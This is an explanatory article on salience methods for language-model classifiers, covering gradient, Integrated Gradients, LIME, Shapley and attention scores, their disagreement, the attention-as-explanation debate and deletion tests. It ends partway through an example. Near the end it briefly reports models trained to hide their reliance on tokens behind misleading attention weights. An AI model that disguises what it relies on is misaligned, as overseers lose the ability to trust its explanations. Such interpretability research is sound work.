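# Can salience methods be trusted to find the tokens that matter to a language model?

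## What does a salience method mean by an important token?

A salience method gives each token in an input text a score for how much it mattered to a particular output of a language model. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Researchers usually display the scores as coloured highlights over the text, and they also call the procedure saliency, input attribution or feature attribution. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) describe the score as the token's relative importance to the model's prediction. They add that researchers still debate the merits of the existing methods.

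Salience methods can disagree about which tokens matter to the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) took a version of the language model BERT that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and ran four salience methods on one of its predictions. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from Grad-L2, the lowest from Gradient times Input (GxI) and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients (IG). As Bastings and colleagues remark, a developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate particular people's names with a verdict would probably not know whether this sentence supports the suspicion or counts against it.

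The methods can disagree like this even when all four computations are correct, because they compute different quantities. Each quantity could reasonably be called "importance".

### The classifier and its gradient

A text classifier of this kind splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. We write xᵢ for the embedding of token i and x for all the embeddings together. The network turns x into a raw score f(x), called the logit, for a class such as "positive". The sigmoid function then converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1.

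If one number in a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount, the logit changes a little too, and the change in the logit divided by the change in the number is a slope. The gradient for token i, written ∇ᵢf below, is the list of these slopes, with one entry for each number in the token's embedding. Software can compute the gradients for all tokens by working backwards through the network once, which is a large part of why gradient methods are popular.

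An analyst can compute the gradient of either the logit or the probability. If a method uses only one gradient, this choice doesn't change how it ranks the tokens within a text, because switching from logit to probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, p(1 − p), which is the sigmoid's slope at probability p. IG combines gradients from many inputs, each with its own p, so the choice can change which token ranks highest.

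### Scores from gradients

Grad-L2 is the simplest of the four methods. Run the model, compute the gradient for each token, and take its length, which means squaring the slopes, adding them up and taking the square root:

scoreᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖₂

The result measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if the token's embedding moved a very short way in the direction that affects the output most. It has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a token that pushed towards the predicted class from one that pushed against it. The movement also doesn't correspond to an actual edit of the text, since a point just beside the embedding of "good" is generally not the embedding of any word. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe plain gradients as limited because they capture the output's behaviour only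 very close to the given input.

GxI multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, number by number, and adds up the products:

scoreᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

GxI is motivated by linear models. If the logit were a weighted sum of the inputs, each weight times its input would be exactly what that input added to the total. A deep network is not linear, but the gradient gives its best linear approximation at the point x, and on that approximation, replacing xᵢ with zeros would lower the output by ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) accordingly describes GxI as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input is set to zero. GxI therefore estimates a contribution, which has to be measured against a baseline input that stands for "no information". Here the baseline is a row of zeros, which is only implicit in the formula but which Shrikumar and colleagues state explicitly.

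Grad-L2 and GxI can score the same token very differently. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, and the gradient for some token is (3, −4). Its Grad-L2 score is √(9 + 16) = 5, whatever the embedding is. If the embedding is (2, 1), GxI gives 3·2 − 4·1 = 2. If it is (1, 2), GxI gives 3·1 − 4·2 = −5. In the second case, the token may well have the highest Grad-L2 score in the sentence and the lowest GxI score. Both would be correct, because the output is very sensitive to the token and, on the straight-line estimate, the token counts against the class. Something similar may explain the two rankings of "eastwood", though the rankings alone do not establish it.

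A token's score also depends on how the gradient is reduced to a single number. Bastings and colleagues list earlier work that used the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute slopes, 7 in the example) and work that used the plain mean, which is −0.5 here because slopes of opposite sign cancel. People have called all of these "the gradient method".

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG to handle inputs that affect the output but have a gradient of zero. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and GxI both give x a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is usually called saturation, and well-trained classifiers are prone to it because a confident prediction often lies where the function is flat.

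The remedy is to look at slopes along the whole route from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

To compute integrated gradients, we average the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the straight line from a baseline b to x. A token's score is the dot product of this average with the difference between the token's embedding and its baseline. In the one-number example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the sum of all the tokens' scores approaches f(x) − f(b) as m grows. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum against f(x) − f(b) and using more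 points if the two do not match.

An IG score is therefore a token's share of the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline. The choice of baseline is thus part of the definition of importance. A black image can serve as the baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. People have used zeros or the embedding of BERT's mask token, the unknown-word token, or the filler token that pads short inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues favoured zeros, though they admitted that an all-zero input corresponds to no valid text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This is a reason to try zeros, but it does not guarantee that a particular model's output on them is neutral.

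### Scores from removing tokens

One can also skip the calculus, take a token out, and see what happens:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

This is leave-one-out removal. A text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each token removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists deletion, masking and replacement of tokens as variants of the same family. The score is the actual difference between two outputs, not a linear approximation, and it measures the effect of removing a token while the rest of the text stays in place. Keeping the rest in place causes trouble in the toy models below. Removal can also make a sentence unnatural, which causes trouble when researchers use removal to test other methods.

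LIME removes many tokens at a time. It starts by drawing random masks, each of them a list z of ones and zeros that says which tokens stay and which go, and runs the model on each thinned-out text. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, giving more weight to texts that are closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φₙ that make the following as small as possible:

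Σ π(z) · [f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ]², summed over the sampled masks z

where f(z) is the model's output on the masked text and π(z) is the closeness weight. The coefficient φᵢ is the score of token i. It comes near to being an average effect of removal: among partly masked versions of this text, how much higher does the output tend to be when the token is present? The user has to decide how many masks to draw, how steeply the weights fall off, and what to put into the gaps. Bastings and colleagues ran it with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 masked versions per text, and filled the gaps with the unknown-word token or the mask token, or closed them up. Because the masks are random, two runs on the same text can give somewhat different scores.

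Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the joint earnings of a group among its members. For a text, the tokens are the members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present and the baseline stands in for the others. Then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that lack token i

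The second bracket is the change in the output when token i is added to the tokens in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the factorials in terms of adding the tokens one at a time in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrive before token i, and the Shapley value is the average change in the output when token i arrives, taken over all possible orders. Like IG scores, Shapley values sum to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline.

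Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the n tokens, or 2ⁿ runs. The film-review sentences in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues average 20 tokens, and a sentence of that length takes 1,048,576 runs. Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about that size. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. One popular method, KernelSHAP, uses the same linear fit as LIME but chooses the weights π(z) so that fitting over all masks gives the exact Shapley values. Much of the difference between LIME and Shapley values is therefore in how heavily each kind of mask is weighted.

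### Attention weights

BERT and its successors contain a component called attention. For each token at each layer, it assigns the input tokens weights that sum to 1 and mixes their representations in those proportions. Because the model already computes these weights, many researchers have read them as importance scores.

Attention weights measure how much of one position's representation flows into another at one step of the computation, not how much this affects the logit. A token can receive a large weight even if later layers ignore the content it carries. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related objection for the older recurrent networks, where attention gives an incomplete picture because a token can also influence the output through the network's memory and running state. BERT has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and from the second layer on, attention mixes representations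 that already blend several tokens. Getting one score per token therefore requires choosing which weights to use and how to combine them.

### Two toy models

The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, each represented by a single number that is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

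In the first model, f = min(1, a + b), either token alone is enough to bring the output to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation. A text analogue is a toxicity classifier given a comment that contains two synonymous insults, "idiot" and "moron". Bastings and colleagues note that a single toxic phrase is enough to make a text toxic in their dataset of Wikipedia comments.

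- At (1, 1) the sum a + b is 2, well past the point where f stops rising. Both slopes are 0, so Grad-L2 is 0 for each token, and GxI is 0 · 1 = 0.
- Removing a leaves f(0, 1) = 1, so the leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. The same goes for b.
- On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both tokens have the value t, and f = min(1, 2t). The slope with respect to a is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 from there on. The average is 0.5, and IG gives 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.5 to each token.
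- If a arrives first, it raises f from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, it adds nothing. The Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and by symmetry b gets the same.

In the second model, f = ab, both tokens are necessary. The phrase "not good" works in roughly the same way if f is the evidence for a negative verdict. "Not" alone is little evidence, and "good" alone would lower the negative score in a real classifier, though the product leaves out that effect. Explicit ratings such as "3 out of 10" also depend on several tokens, since "3" alone indicates nothing. Bastings and colleagues cite work which found that BERT classifiers of film reviews rely on such strings.

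- The slope of ab with respect to a is b, which is 1 at the input. Grad-L2 is 1 for each token, and GxI is 1 · 1 = 1.
- Removing a gives f(0, 1) = 0, so leave-one-out gives 1 − 0 = 1, and likewise for b.
- Along the straight line the slope with respect to a is t, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. IG gives 0.5 to each token.
- If a arrives first, the output stays at 0. If it arrives second, the output jumps from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for each token.

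LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the masks. If all four possible masks get equal weight, each token's coefficient is 0.5 in both models. If the fully masked text gets almost no weight because it is so far from the original, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, which are 0 for both tokens in the first model and 1 for both in the second.

| Method | Either token suffices | Both tokens necessary | What the score measures |
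|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Sensitivity to a tiny change in the token |
| GxI | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Straight-line estimate of the token's contribution relative to zero |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Effect of removing this token alone |
| LIME, all masks equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Average effect of the token's presence across masked texts |
| IG | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Share of the change along a straight path from the baseline |
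| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Average change when the token arrives, over all orders |

In both models the output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. IG and Shapley scores sum to this change of 1 in both models, while GxI and leave-one-out scores sum to 0 in the first and 2 in the second. But IG and Shapley values give identical scores for two models with opposite logic, so a reader who sees only "0.5, 0.5" cannot tell whether one insult would have been enough for the verdict or both words were needed. Leave-one-out does distinguish the two models, but in the first it scores both tokens as irrelevant, even though the comment would have passed as harmless without both.

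IG and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a baseline of zeros. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because f rises only once both inputs are added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Both methods are based on general principles, or axioms, and whether to appeal to such principles is itself disputed.

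Changing only the baseline can change the scores, even though the method, the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey work through f = ab with the baseline (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). Now a has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so IG gives (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5). For "not good", the scores then measure what "good" adds to a text that already contains "not".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that any highlight over an input assumes that some parts matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. The parts are not independent in either toy model, because what a contributes depends entirely on whether b is there. One number per token cannot express that, so some researchers score pairs of tokens or pairs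 of longer phrases. Sun describes such methods alongside the ordinary kind. Pairwise explanations are longer and harder to read, since a text of n tokens has n ordinary scores but n² scores for ordered pairs.

### Faithful and plausible highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue against judging an explanation by how sensible it looks, which is how most people would choose among the four highlighted versions of the "eastwood" sentence. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often confused the two. Salience scores are faithful if they reflect what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something.

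The tokens that matter to a human reader may not matter to the model, and vice versa. To a person, an actor's or director's surname has little bearing on whether a review is favourable, so a highlight that skips "eastwood" and marks an adjective looks right. But if the model learned to associate the name with a verdict, that highlight is wrong, and a developer needs the one that marks the name, even though it looks odd. Similarly, when a classifier relies on "3 out of 10" to judge a review, a highlight on "boring" would satisfy nearly everyone but misrepresent what the model used.

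Jacovi and Goldberg keep human judgement out of the evaluation because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking annotators which words *should* matter and comparing the scores with their choices does not solve this problem, because it rewards a method for matching human reasoning. The comparison fails when a model reasons badly, which is when an explanation is most useful. People do sometimes know what a model relied on, for instance because they built the dependence in on purpose. Researchers have used this as a test by planting a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label, in the training data. Their knowledge then comes from how they built the data and from checks on the model, not from how the highlight looks.

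Evidence that highlights help people does not show that they are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, and they make better decisions than they would without the system. Yet none of the highlights is faithful to the model, since the tokens are chosen at random. No real system knows when the model is wrong, but Jacovi and Goldberg say that any correlation between plausibility and correctness will produce some of the same effect. Sun calls this sort of benefit utility and distinguishes it from both faithfulness and plausibility.

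Sun's measurements suggest that the distinction also matters outside invented examples. Sun compared highlights made of single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs, and the phrase pairs did best on most properties. They also showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's output falls when one deletes the top-scored parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so this is moderate evidence at best.

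The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An absurd explanation would at least put the judge on guard, but they write that a plausible, unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution (2020)* goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

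Researchers cannot directly observe what a model relied on, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. The most common test deletes the top-scored tokens (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those tokens (sufficiency), and measures the change in the output. Sun (2026) concludes that findings about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

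## If two methods pick different tokens, is one of them wrong?

Two methods can rank the same tokens differently and both be right, because they may compute different quantities, as in the toy models. Even so, researchers have often judged a new method by whether it agrees with an established one. The best-known dispute about salience, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, began with this kind of argument.

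### How much the methods disagree

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two quick estimators of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the text with its activation on a baseline input, and passes the differences back through the network to the tokens. The paper applied the methods to two classifiers, a BiLSTM (an older recurrent network that reads a text in both directions) and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). It used 500 test texts from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The other three contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides, for example, whether one contradicts the other.

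They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens in a text:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that the two methods put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for reversed rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

The average τ between methods was 0.27, so two methods put about 63 per cent of token pairs in the same order. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, which means the methods agreed on 55 per cent of pairs, when random rankings would agree on 50. The gap between models was wider for IG and DeepLIFT, which had a τ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT on short film-review sentences.

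These averages may make the methods look worse than they are, because τ weights all pairs of tokens equally, including pairs of unimportant ones. Suppose only three of a sentence's 20 tokens matter, and two methods both put those three at the top in the same order but rank the other 17 at random. Of the sentence's 190 pairs of tokens, the methods agree on the 54 that include an important token, and on the other 136 their agreements and disagreements roughly cancel. The expected τ is 54/190, or 0.28, which is about the average that Neely and colleagues found. So two methods can have a low τ and still agree completely about the tokens a developer would look at.

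Comparing only the top tokens avoids this problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, did this for a recurrent network that sorts news sentences into four topics. They ran six methods on 7,600 test sentences: the plain gradient, GxI, IG, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), LIME and KernelSHAP. Then they compared each pair of methods on their top 11 tokens, a quarter of the average sentence. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of tokens that two top-k lists have in common:

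feature agreement = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k

Another measure, rank agreement, counts a shared token only if it has the same position in both lists. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher among the gradient methods, with 0.61 between GxI and the plain gradient. For comparison, two random lists of 11 tokens from a sentence of 44 would average 0.25 for feature agreement and 0.02 for rank agreement.

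Rank agreement is a strict measure. If one method ranks five tokens a, b, c, d, e and another ranks them b, c, d, e, a, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. But the feature agreement of 0.61 still means that about four of the 11 highlighted tokens differ. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain much of this difference, since Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing significantly.

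Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that measured agreement also depends on how many top tokens are compared. They trained DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared six methods on the trained model. When every method contributes k tokens, their agreement score is k divided by the number of different tokens on the combined lists. Two lists with nothing in common therefore score 0.5, and identical lists score 1. As k approaches the length of the sentence, every method selects nearly every token, so the score approaches 1 whatever the methods compute.

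At small k, LIME and a variant of SHAP agreed best by a clear margin, and pairs that included IG or GxI agreed least. Agreement rose with k for most of the other pairs. Kamp and colleagues point out that these results contradict those of Krishna and colleagues, who found that the gradient methods agreed most with each other. The two groups used different models and tasks. Krishna and colleagues also ranked tokens by absolute score, while Kamp and colleagues ranked them by signed score. A token with a score of −5 could therefore come first in one ranking and last in the other, which may explain some of the contradiction.

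Kamp and colleagues propose letting k vary with the method and the sentence. They select a token if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence's average. This selects about 4.5 tokens per sentence for the SHAP variant and 7.3 for IG, and it brings IG and GxI closer to the other methods. The gain is modest. For GxI, agreement improved by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 but by only 0.02 over a fixed k of 4, and neither IG nor GxI improved over a fixed k above 5. The procedure doesn't change the scores, so it makes the highlighted tokens agree more without making any method more faithful.

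These figures all describe small, older classifiers and should not be read as disagreement rates for the much larger models of 2026. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still rely on Krishna and colleagues for the extent of disagreement.

### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, the order of those features and the direction of each feature's effect.

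In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations for one network's predictions about criminal defendants, and said which explanation they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was offered and GxI 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition selects for plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against. A further 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tables of data, so the preference for KernelSHAP may not carry over to text.

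Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of 14 people (86 per cent) who had met disagreements in their own work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving them. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five did not know what to do. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but it is notable that so few people mentioned testing the explanations.

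### The dispute over attention weights

Most of the dispute concerns BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. The network first turns each token t into a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that also carries information from the surrounding tokens. The classifier bases its prediction on the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its attention weight αₜ:

h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights measured the importance of each token, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on seven text classification tasks, as well as on question answering and sentence-pair tasks.

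Their first experiment compared attention with leave-one-out scores and with a gradient score equivalent to the size of GxI, computed with the attention weights held fixed. For the BiLSTM classifiers, the average τ between attention and the gradient score ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted class. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each token separately, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This fits their diagnosis that the BiLSTM mixes information across tokens, so the weight on a hidden state no longer corresponds to one word.

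The second experiment changed only the attention weights of a trained model. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste", but weights that fell mainly on "was" gave practically the same output. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the hospital notes of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in those notes are decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

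Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the rest of the network, regardless of which words those states came from. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main models, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences. Setting the top-weighted sentence's weight to zero usually had more effect than doing the same to a random sentence, but in 84 to 90 per cent of the test texts, neither change altered the predicted class.

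Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 of their models that mixed information across tokens, the gradient ranking changed the class first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Unlike the correlations of Jain and Wallace, this comparison doesn't assume that gradients are right, because it measures both rankings by how soon the model's predicted class changes.

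Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiment convincing but criticized the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they never showed that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, and they proposed four tests.

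- **Uniform weights.** They trained models in which every token gets the same weight. On two news datasets this cost less than 0.01 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Attention does little there, so changing it shows little. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients whom the model classified as not diabetic it varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
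- **Guiding a simpler model.** They gave the attention weights to a network that sees each token on its own, and checked whether the weights helped it to classify.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the search of Jain and Wallace, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

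The F1 scores from the guiding test were as follows.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

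The original model's attention weights helped on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on all but one. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the tokens. The test shows that the weights mark words informative about the label, but the BiLSTM may not have relied on those words, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness.

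The trained adversary counts against attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that matched the original's F1 on all four tasks with clearly different attention, though the differences were smaller than those in the text-by-text search. They accept that this should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) later went further and trained models to put little attention on certain tokens while demonstrably relying on them, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recounts.

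Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute over attention had skipped the more basic question of why researchers didn't use salience methods instead. Its participants mostly wanted to tell a model developer which input tokens mattered to a prediction, which is what salience methods are for. Unlike attention weights, gradients follow the whole computation from input to output, and computing them takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could simply use them.

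This is a good argument against using attention by default, but it doesn't show that any salience method works. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular one, and they concede that some are unreliable and that token scores explain a prediction only in a very narrow sense. They also allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what the parts of a network do.

Research has largely refuted the claim that raw attention weights are faithful importance scores. But the weights are not meaningless, since they track importance fairly well in simple networks and when a few words decide the output. The evidence is also narrow. Bastings and Filippova note that random attention weights barely affect text classifiers, while uniform weights badly damage translation systems, so classification may have been the wrong task to study. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*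 (2024) observes that Jain and Wallace relied mainly on experiments, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter. For newer models with many attention layers, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to check by intervening on the model, for instance by disabling a component.

### What disagreement proves

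Jain and Wallace took care not to call gradients or leave-one-out scores the ground truth. They also answered the objection that attention correlated weakly with these scores because unimportant tokens add noise. Such noise should have lowered all the correlations alike, but the gradient and leave-one-out scores correlated much better with each other than either did with attention.

The pattern did not hold for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues combined that model's attention weights across layers with a procedure called attention rollout. The result had an average τ of 0.17 with the salience methods, which had an average τ of 0.11 with each other. Judged by correlation, attention was no more of an outlier than LIME or IG, so anyone applying that standard would have to reject nearly all the methods. Neely and colleagues instead dropped the standard, which they call "agreement as evaluation".

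Disagreement shows that a method is wrong only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. GxI and leave-one-out nearly meet this condition if leave-one-out replaces the token's embedding with zeros, because GxI then estimates the leave-one-out score. If the two scores differ widely, GxI is a bad estimate for that text. Two runs of LIME with different random masks also estimate the same coefficients, so a large difference means that at least one run used too few masks.

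Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are a less clear case. Both estimate Shapley values, yet Neely and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.28 between them. If both estimate the same Shapley values against the same baseline, at least one must often be far off. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the methods are not interchangeable.

Most pairs of methods do not estimate the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey write that it is "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method builds in its own assumptions about what counts as importance. Neely and colleagues add that a text may have several equally faithful rankings of its tokens. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, there may be no fact about the model that makes one more important than the other, and two methods that rank them differently will appear to disagree.

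This defence has limits, because developers usually have a definite question. Someone who suspects that a film-review classifier has learned to react to "eastwood" wants to know whether the classification would change if another name replaced it. A method can compute its own quantity correctly and still give a misleading answer to that question. The mistake is then in using the score to answer a question it wasn't designed for. Disagreement between methods is a useful warning that the developer hasn't yet specified which question they are asking.

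### Why agreement proves little

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In the toy model with two insults, Grad-L2, GxI and leave-one-out all score both words at zero, so someone using all three might conclude that neither word contributed to the output.

Related methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a linear model, are especially likely to share errors. Neely and colleagues cite Camburu and colleagues (2019), who found that LIME and SHAP both tend to give the top score to a token that contributes nothing. The close agreement that Kamp and colleagues saw between LIME and a SHAP variant may therefore reflect the methods' similarity more than the model's behavior. For this reason, Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant out of their averages. One such pair, IG and Grad-SHAP, had a τ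 of 0.97 on the BiLSTM and the short film reviews.

Correlation would be weak evidence even without shared errors. Let T be the true ranking of the tokens, G a reference method such as the gradient, and A a new method under test. For the ordinary correlation coefficient r, applied to ranks, the correlation between A and T can lie anywhere in the range

r(A,G) · r(G,T) ± √[(1 − r(A,G)²)(1 − r(G,T)²)]

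If both known correlations are 0.7, the range is 0.49 ± 0.51, so the new method could correlate perfectly with the truth or not at all. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because nobody knows r(G,T). Critics of a method face the same problem, because a method with zero correlation to this reference could still have a correlation of 0.71 with the truth.

Using agreement as a target creates a further problem. If researchers score attention by its correlation with IG, a copy of IG gets the best possible score, and a method more faithful than IG loses marks wherever it corrects one of IG's errors. Neely and colleagues mention work that changed a BiLSTM's hidden states so that attention correlated better with IG, and that presented the higher correlation as a gain in faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's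 training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may be convenient for developers, and its proponents treat explanations as one signal among several for checking a model. But once a model has been trained to make the methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Rank correlation is informative when researchers know from another source that one of the two rankings is correct. Neely and colleagues recommend using it only then, and otherwise using tests that directly measure specific properties of a method.

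## Does deleting a token show whether it mattered?

Deletion tests assume only that a model becomes less confident when it loses the tokens it relied on. They don't require human judgements about which words should matter, or another salience method as the standard.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the test in its usual form. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the k tokens with the highest salience scores. The two deletion metrics are

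comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model lost confidence without the tokens, and low sufficiency is good because the model kept its confidence with only those tokens. Both scores can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after the supposedly important tokens were deleted.

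Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "a slow but deeply moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and three salience methods each pick two tokens. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

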